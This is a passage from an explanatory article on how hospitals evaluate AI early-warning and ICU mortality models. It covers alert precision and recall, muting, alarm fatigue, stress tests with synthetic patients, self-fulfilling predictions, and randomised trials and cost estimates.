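The 49% and 25% figures probably differ because the higher one includes alerts at any time before the patient deteriorated, while the lower one includes only those in the last 12 hours. About half of the alerts came within 12 hours of the event, and half of 49% is about 25%. Scoring every six hours in the pilot, instead of every hour, may also have lowered recall, because the software had fewer chances to catch a rising risk.

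### Nurses who screen the alerts

When Kaiser extended the system to its other 19 hospitals in the region, it stopped showing the scores to ward staff. Specially trained nurses watched the alerts remotely and checked each flagged patient's records before contacting the rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse examined the patient and called the doctor. Rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients to leave when they answered an alert.

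Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the staggered rollout of the system across groups of hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the alert threshold but the hospital did not yet have the system. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the system and 20.4% without it. After adjusting for differences between the patients, mortality was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%).

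The adjusted difference was 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients who reached the threshold. If the system caused that difference, responding to its false alarms was well worth the effort. The researchers also checked whether attention to flagged patients had harmed the others and found no sign of it. Mortality among ward patients who never reached the threshold was 3% lower with the system, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

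The evidence that the alerts themselves saved lives is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Kaiser did not randomise patients, and practical considerations determined the order in which most hospitals joined. The researchers found no clear differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes in care directives that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture had helped patients. They also note that 21 hospitals shared the cost of the remote nurses, and that a single hospital might not be able to afford them.

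Stanford Hospital sent its alerts directly to the patient's nurse and doctor, who met to discuss the patient using a checklist. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the hospital chose a threshold at which precision and recall were both about 20%. Staff therefore discussed about five patients for each true case, roughly half as many as in Kaiser's pilot. The model missed about four in five cases.

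### The same sepsis model at four health systems

A threshold that gives a manageable workload at one hospital may not do so at another. Epic Systems, an electronic health record vendor, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of this model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. All four had adjusted it to their own past patients before using it.

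To compare the four systems, the researchers found the score at each one that gave a recall of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC-ROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision, counted by encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true alert, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
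| Alerts per true alert, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per true alert, sepsis during the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Michigan's recall would have been below 60% at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory, at Michigan's threshold of 14, would have raised more alerts than it needed to reach 60% recall. MetroHealth had the highest AUC-ROC but not the highest precision, because sepsis was rarest there. Similarly, of the two warning scores in Romero-Brufau and colleagues' paper, the one with the higher AUC-ROC did not have the higher precision.

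The last three rows count every score above the threshold as an alert. An alert ten hours before sepsis begins counts as false with a 4-hour prediction window but true with a 12-hour window. The 4-hour figure of 69 at Michigan therefore doesn't mean that 68 of 69 flagged patients never developed sepsis. Staff who want a list of patients to watch can use the figures for the whole stay, while those who would start treatment immediately need the 4-hour or 12-hour figures.

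Wong and colleagues interpret the 12-hour figures as the number of alerts a hospital must manage to catch one case of sepsis. The actual number may be higher, because one patient can trigger several true alerts before sepsis begins, and each counts as a success.

Without muting, checking false alerts would be a heavy workload. For sepsis within 4 hours, specificity at Michigan was 96%, so about 4% of the scores that were not followed by sepsis reached the threshold. With 96 scores per patient per day, that is almost four false alerts per patient, or about 77 a day in a 20-bed unit. If each took ten minutes to check, staff would spend almost 13 hours a day on them.

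The 60% recall is also higher than the model would achieve across all sepsis patients at these hospitals. Epic's model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers recall from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

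### Six false alerts or twenty-four

The number of false alerts per true one depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on the same Epic model at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The data covered 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis. Tufts had not adjusted the model to its own patients, and clinicians did not see the scores.

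To count by patient, the researchers took one score from each stay. If the patient developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and otherwise the highest score in the whole stay. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, recall was 62% and precision was 14.5%, so there were about 6 false alerts for every true one.

The count by prediction included one score per patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. This was the patient's highest score from the previous two hours, and it was checked against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. Precision averaged 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUC-ROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

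An invented example with three patients and hourly scores shows why the counts differ. Patient A develops sepsis at hour 20, and B and C never do. An alert is true if sepsis begins within the next eight hours. After an alert, muting blocks further alerts about that patient for eight hours.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with a score above the threshold | 2, 3, 4, 16, 17, 18 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 12 hours |
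| Counted by patient | 1 true | 1 false | 1 false | 1 true, 2 false |
| Counted by prediction | 3 true, 3 false | 5 false | 1 false | 3 true, 9 false |
| Alerts with muting | 1 true, 1 false | 1 false | 1 false | 1 true, 3 false |

Counting by patient leaves out A's three early false alerts and treats B's five as one. At Tufts, too, a false alert outside the eight hours before sepsis did not count against the model if the patient later developed sepsis.

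Differences in length of stay also made the count by patient look better at Tufts. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues add that selection by patient is impossible on a real ward because it requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin.

#### The opposite result in an ICU

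Counting by patient can also make a model look worse. In *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021) tested how well a simple warning score predicted code blue events (emergency calls for cardiac arrest and similar crises) in ICU patients in San Francisco. About 7% of the patients in the analysis had a code blue event.

When the researchers counted any alarm during the whole ICU stay, the score had a recall of 97% but a precision of only 9%. Patients without a code blue stayed for a median of 161 hours, and 77% of them triggered at least one alarm. When the researchers counted only alarms in the 12 hours before a code blue, and in random 12-hour periods for the other patients, recall fell to 87% and precision rose to 23%.

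The higher precision, about one true alarm in four, is calculated from one 12-hour period per patient, and 7% of those periods end in a code blue. But a patient who stays 161 hours has about 13 such periods. A rough calculation that includes all of them gives a precision of about 2%, so far fewer than one alarm in four would probably be true on a working shift.

Before installing a model, a hospital should therefore look for both the number of patients flagged, which indicates how many new reviews staff would have to do, and the number of alerts, which indicates how often the software would interrupt them.

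### What muting does

In the example with three patients, muting cuts 12 alerts to 4 but leaves three false alerts for every true one. When Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the number of alerts also fell substantially, but precision remained low.

Muting can greatly reduce the number of alerts because so many are repeats. Gadhoumi and colleagues cite a study in which muting for just 15 minutes removed 90% of the alerts from a model that predicts low blood pressure in the ICU. In another study, muting removed 55% of the alerts from a model for patients in a heart and lung surgery ICU.

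Muting can also hide a useful warning. If patient A had triggered one alert at hour 11, nine hours before sepsis, it would have counted as false and muted the software until hour 19. Staff would not have received the alerts at hours 16, 17 and 18. At Tufts, eight hours of muting lowered the AUC-ROC by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts were silencing later ones closer to the start of sepsis.

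How much that matters depends on what staff do after the first alert. If they watch the patient more closely, they lose little when the software mutes later alerts. If they decide the first alert was false and move on, they could miss a later alert that might have changed their minds. A hospital could reduce this risk by allowing a new alert when the patient's score rises well above the level that triggered the first one.

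Changing how the software calculates a score can also reduce repeat alarms. When Gadhoumi and colleagues updated their score with every new measurement, it produced 0.19 false alarms per patient per hour. They then calculated it every two hours from the worst measurements in that period. False alarms fell to 0.08 per patient per hour, and recall stayed at about 80%. In a 20-bed unit, that would reduce false alarms from about 91 a day to 38.

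### The alarms that ICU staff already hear

A mortality alert would reach staff who already hear alarms all day. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 patient monitor alarms in 31 days, in a unit with about 20 occupied beds. Staff acted on 5% of them. Each bed had a new monitor alarm about every 88 seconds, or about every 69 seconds with ventilator alarms included.

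*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites an average of about 150 alarms per bed per day in other units, compared with almost 1,000 in the unit above. Differences in patients, alarm settings and counting methods could all contribute to the gap. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no response in older studies, which suggests that most alarms need no response in either kind of unit.

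These figures cannot be compared directly with a mortality model's precision. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* (Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes false alarms, caused by faulty measurements, from non-actionable ones, where the measurement is right but nobody needs to act. A mortality alert about a patient who survives may be neither, if the patient survived because staff responded.

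A mortality model would barely increase the number of alarms. Even at a threshold of 0.10, the unit in the earlier table would have fewer than two flags a day, compared with more than 19,000 monitor alarms a day in the unit that counted them. But a mortality alert requires a review of the whole patient, which takes much longer than the few seconds a nurse needs to silence a monitor. If staff see these alerts as more of the same alarms, they may dismiss them just as quickly.

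### How staff respond when most alarms are false

There is no agreed precision below which staff stop responding, but several studies suggest that their response weakens as false alarms become more common. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a finding that fatigue increases when the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%. In the running example, that share covers a similar range, from 48% at a threshold of 0.50 to 76% at 0.10.

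Staff often respond poorly to ICU alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers recorded nurses' responses before and after introducing a manual on handling alarms. They counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They counted it as ineffective if the nurse silenced the alarm without finding the cause, ignored it or responded late. The share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47%, so more than half were still ineffective.

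The same happens with risk scores. Escobar, Liu and colleagues describe a hospital study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of NEWS, a British early warning score. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and bedside nurses largely ignored the score.

Automation can make this worse. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* points out that ward staff using paper charts often chose not to pass on an alert, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Software that sends every alert removes this informal filter. Kaiser's remote nurses restored a similar filter, but they were trained and assigned to check the records first.

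Most of this evidence concerns monitor alarms or ward scores, and much of it is observational, so it can't show how ICU staff would respond to a mortality alert with a precision of 25%. They might take the alert more seriously than a monitor alarm because it is rare, or less seriously because it doesn't indicate a particular treatment.

### Measuring the workload before the launch

A hospital can count its alerts before showing them to clinicians. In a two-week trial at Kaiser's pilot hospitals, programmers phoned selected doctors about flagged patients instead of displaying alerts in the records. The doctors learned what kinds of patients reached the threshold, and the team used real cases to improve its procedures. Dummett and colleagues list an acceptable number of alerts per day among the things to settle before launch. Two weeks is long enough to count alerts, but a small unit would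 see too few deaths in that time to measure recall or precision.

The most useful chart for this purpose plots alerts per patient-day against the share of events the model catches. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* includes this chart for a model that predicts crises in children's intensive care, with separate curves for different scoring intervals and muting periods. The test data covered 60,251 patient-days and 504 events, about one every 120 patient-days. If a model raised one alert every ten patient-days and caught every event, staff would answer about 12 alerts for each event.

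Daily averages can hide busy periods. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours after arrival reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Wong and colleagues also found that alerts clustered soon after admission. An ICU model that scores patients at 24 hours would raise each alert at the same time of day that the patient arrived. If most patients arrive in the evening, evening and night staff would do most of the reviews, so the hospital should count alerts by shift as well as by day.

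## Does higher recall make patients safer?

Higher recall makes patients safer only if the extra flags lead staff to save patients who would otherwise have died. Researchers usually measure recall on old records, where preventable and unavoidable deaths count the same and nobody acted on the flags. To find out whether a model prevents deaths, they have to compare patients whose staff can see its predictions with patients whose staff cannot, and few have done so.

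### Deaths that a flag could prevent

In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) distinguish preventable hospital deaths, which better treatment could reduce, from nonpreventable ones, where the aim may be to let a patient die at home.

In this invented example, 100 patients would die under usual care, and two models each raise 200 false alarms. When a model flags one of these 100 patients who has a treatable problem that staff have overlooked, staff save the patient 40% of the time. Flags for the rest of the 100 do not affect survival.

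| | Deaths under usual care | Flagged by model A | Flagged by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment would work | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Staff expect the death and already treat the patient fully | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Staff have overlooked a treatable problem | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Recall | | 70% | 45% |
| Precision | | 26% | 18% |
| Deaths prevented | | 2 | 8 |

Model A has better recall and precision, and therefore a better F1 score, but model B prevents four times as many deaths.

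Real models may mostly catch patients who are hard to save, because a patient with several failing organs is also easy to identify. The training records add to this tendency. If staff noticed a dangerous problem and treated it successfully, the patient appears in the records as a survivor, so a high share of the recorded deaths are ones that usual care could not prevent. Nobody knows how strong the effect is. A hospital could estimate it by asking clinicians to read the charts of patients who died and judge which deaths earlier action might have prevented, although the clinicians would often disagree.

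Flagging a patient whose death is unavoidable can still help that patient. At Duke University's hospitals, where Brajer and colleagues built their model, clinicians wanted goals-of-care conversations to happen sooner after admission. The number of deaths prevented doesn't measure whether the model achieves that.

### Patients with extreme vital signs

A model can also have high recall on a test set and still fail to recognise some dangerous conditions. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues created 177,507 artificial patients to look for such failures. The team, led from Virginia Tech, trained models on 48 hours of ICU measurements from MIMIC-III or eICU, then tested whether the models predicted a high risk of death for patients with dangerous vital signs.

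Almost all the artificial patients came from the records of five real survivors with healthy measurements. The researchers changed one or more vital signs, such as blood pressure or breathing rate, to values within the range seen in the databases, and varied them slightly from hour to hour. Another 970 cases had different scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. For 12 further cases, the researchers started from three other survivors and used gradient ascent, which repeatedly changed the measurements in the direction that most increased the model's error. This produced patients who got worse over the 48 hours.

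The table shows the share of dangerous cases that three of the models detected. An LSTM is a neural network that processes measurements in time order, and the channel-wise version processes each vital sign separately before combining the results.

| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign at a dangerous level | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs at dangerous levels | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
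| Condition worsening over 48 hours | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Pias and colleagues report that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries, but the table shows large differences between models and tests. Logistic regression did worst when several vital signs were abnormal, though it responded most consistently to low coma scores. When six vital signs were dangerously high, it gave every case a lower risk than the healthy record that case came from. One reason is that its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a measurement increases, so it can't treat both very low and very high blood pressure as dangerous.

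The researchers also tested XGBoost and a similar method, AdaBoost, which barely reacted to abnormal vital signs. The random forest responded to most of them but not to very fast breathing. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, did better than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures. Resampling the training data or weighting deaths more heavily helped little.

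Lowering the threshold would not have fixed some of these failures. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 to 0.08 for patients with a body temperature below 34°C. The threshold was 0.22, but they would have been missed even at 0.10.

An ordinary test set can hide such a blind spot because few of its patients have extreme values. If 10 of the 1,068 deaths in the running example followed dangerously slow breathing, missing all 10 would lower XGBoost's recall by less than one percentage point.

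#### What artificial patients can't show

The artificial patients had no observed outcomes. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges for healthy people. If a patient's vital signs stayed at dangerous levels, the researchers counted the patient as a death. But an ICU patient with high blood sugar for two days may be ill without being likely to die, so a low predicted risk is not always an error. The low prediction may also reflect the prompt treatment that past patients with the same abnormality received.

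Some cases may be physically implausible, because the researchers changed one vital sign and left the others healthy. A person who breathes dangerously slowly for 48 hours is unlikely to keep normal oxygen levels throughout. The dangerous cases also can't be used to measure false alarms, because an alarm on a dangerous case is correct.

The study by Pias and colleagues can't support the claim in Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* that 66% of critical injuries would go unnoticed if hospitals used current models. The artificial patients don't reflect how often each condition occurs, and nurses and bedside monitors would notice many of the extreme values without a model. The tests are useful for finding conditions in which a particular model needs a backup. The researchers suggest using simple medical rules to identify obvious danger before the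 model makes a prediction.

### How acting on flags changes a model's scores

Once staff act on a model's flags, they change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. A correct flag is counted as a false alarm when treatment saves a patient who would have died. A false alarm is counted as correct if staff respond by withdrawing treatment and a patient who would have lived dies.

The table applies both effects to XGBoost at a threshold of 0.10, using invented rates. In the second column, treatment saves one in five of the flagged patients who would otherwise have died. In the third, staff limit life support for flagged patients, and one in ten of those who would otherwise have survived dies.

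| | Staff never see the flags | Flags lead to effective treatment | Flags lead to limits on life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1,068 | 912 | 1,321 |
| Deaths flagged | 778 | 622 | 1,031 |
| Apparent false alarms | 2,530 | 2,686 | 2,277 |
| Recall | 72.8% | 68.2% | 78.0% |
| Precision | 23.5% | 18.8% | 31.2% |

Effective treatment prevents 156 deaths but lowers recall and precision, while limiting life support causes 253 deaths and raises both. A hospital that monitored only these two measures might switch off the helpful system and keep the harmful one.

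Researchers can avoid the problem by running a model without showing anyone its predictions. Brajer and colleagues did this for two months at one Duke hospital, covering 5,273 admissions and 84 deaths, and got an AUC-ROC of 0.86. Their model predicts death for all adult inpatients, not only those in the ICU. It ranked new patients well, but the test can't show whether doctors would have used the predictions to help patients.

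### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A model can rank patients better after a hospital starts using it because its use has harmed them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which this happens. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC-ROC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it to decide on treatment, and harmful if its use worsens outcomes for a group of patients.

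In their main example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those who a model predicts will survive for six months. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Without it, 70 of the first group survive but only 20 of the second. The hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, and its model correctly predicts survival of 70% and 40% under that policy. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

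| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths | 90 | 110 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 20 deaths and raises the AUC-ROC by widening the survival gap between the two groups. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could raise AUC-ROC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

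#### The conditions behind the result

The proof covers a case with one treatment and a model that uses one characteristic with two possible values, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the hospital used the model, either everyone or nobody received the treatment. Afterwards, treatment depends on the prediction, and the mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, if the treatment harms neither group and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome, AUC-ROC never falls. Whether this is harmful depends on the earlier policy. If everyone used to receive the treatment, patients with a poor predicted outcome lose it, and any who would have benefited do worse. If nobody used to receive it, the same rise in AUC-ROC comes from patients with a good predicted outcome doing even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention ventilators in a pandemic as a treatment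 doctors might reserve this way.

The pattern reverses when doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients, which is the purpose of most mortality alarms. If nobody received the treatment before and it helps the flagged patients, AUC-ROC falls because their outcomes move closer to everyone else's. A hospital that abandoned the model because of that fall would end a policy that was saving lives.

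The proof does not fully apply to ICU care, because doctors have always varied treatment from patient to patient and mortality models use many measurements. So a hospital can't tell from a change in AUC-ROC whether its own ICU model has helped or harmed patients. But the radiotherapy example shows that good performance after installation does not prove that a model is safe.

#### What calibration can reveal

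In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have revealed that something had changed, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do under the new policy. If the hospital then recalibrated the model to predict 20%, the prediction would be accurate again, but it would seem to give doctors an even better reason to withhold the treatment.

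Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after its introduction only if it never changes treatment for patients whose outcome the treatment affects. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far, because a treatment can have drawbacks that the predicted outcome leaves out. If the hospital had given radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't improve their survival.

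They recommend testing such models in cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign groups of caregivers to see the predictions or not. Researchers then compare patients' outcomes between the two arms, so the result doesn't depend on the model's accuracy scores.

### Trials that counted deaths

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report a trial of this kind in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. *Nature Medicine* published it on 2 April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

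CONCERN predicts whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours from how nurses document their care. For example, a worried nurse may check a patient more often or write extra notes. The software updates its prediction hourly and shows it to nurses and doctors as a green, yellow or red icon. This can help even when a nurse is already concerned, because it makes that concern visible to the doctor.

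The trial ran in four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States, for a year in each system between October 2020 and October 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, 21 of them ICUs, to either show the score or continue with usual care, with 37 units in each group. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

| | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
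|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned ICU transfers | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, so 0.64 means that the death rate was about 36% lower in the CONCERN units. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The study found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. Stays averaged 6.6 days in the CONCERN units and 7.2 days in the others. Both these averages and the adjusted ratio of 0.914 imply a reduction of about 8.6%, although Rossetti and colleagues report 11.2%.

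The increase in ICU transfers would be expected if staff responded to the score by moving patients sooner. It also makes the result on deaths harder to interpret, because the analysis stopped following each patient at the first serious event. If a patient moved to the ICU unexpectedly and died there, the death was not among the 181 or the 265 counted. Judging by the adjusted ratios, the CONCERN units had about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more ICU transfers. The uncounted deaths could explain the whole difference only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, but a count of every death in hospital would give a clearer answer.

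The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any of the measured events. This focuses the results on patients whom staff were trying to save, whose deaths are more likely to be preventable. But if the score prompted more of these orders, some patients who were about to die would have been excluded from the CONCERN group. Comparing the number of orders in the two groups would show whether that happened.

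Even with these reservations, the trial is stronger evidence of benefit than high recall or the lower mortality in Kaiser's rollout, which was not randomised. But an ICU mortality model might not have the same effect, because CONCERN predicts deterioration rather than death alone, and the trial's main results combine ICUs with ordinary wards.

Two other randomised trials tested alerts outside ICUs, with different results. One covered 571 patients on eight medical wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital.

 

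*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested software that sent alerts to the rapid response team for some patients and hid them for the others. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% moved to the ICU, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 7 points lower with alerts sent to 6 points higher, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect.

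The other trial, in Taiwan, tested software that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a hospital patient's risk of death, and alerts the doctor. *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* reports that, among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. ICU and drug costs were higher in the alert group, which suggests that doctors responded to the alerts by treating some patients more intensively.

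Recall measures how well a model identifies patients at risk, but part of the difference between trials may come from the response to its alerts. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* separates identifying patients who are getting worse from responding to them, and notes that much existing research concerns identification.

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a mortality model used in ICUs reduces deaths.

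### A cost estimate that assumes the benefit

Without such a trial, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, estimated the value of an ICU mortality model by assuming that its alerts save lives. The model, VC-MORS, predicts the risk of death within six hours. Some of the study's authors are affiliated with its developer, the South Korean company AITRICS. Lee and colleagues state that academic researchers controlled the insurance data and the analysis. But AITRICS supplied the assumed price of 1.2 million won (about $890) per ICU admission.

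The analysis assumes that VC-MORS correctly flags 55.1% of the ICU patients who would die, which was its recall in an earlier study. It then lowers those patients' risk of death by 15%, a figure taken from research on specialist doctors and remote monitoring teams in ICUs. Multiplying the two percentages gives a fall of about 8.3% in ICU deaths.

On these assumptions, the software costs about 8.4 million won ($6,200) for each additional year of life in full health, well below the 40 million won that the researchers take as acceptable in South Korea. They estimate an 84% probability that it is good value. The software would remain good value at prices up to about 6.5 million won per admission, so its price matters less than the assumed benefit. Lee and colleagues also tried reductions of 10% and 5%, and the software still looked worthwhile, but these scenarios assume that correct alerts save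 lives, which is in doubt. They acknowledge that their results are not direct evidence that the software reduces deaths.

The analysis also treats all flagged deaths as equally preventable and assigns no separate cost to false alarms, although the researchers recognise that false alarms add to staff workload. By this calculation, software that flagged every ICU patient would have a recall of 100% and cut deaths by 15%, almost twice as much as VC-MORS, at the same cost.
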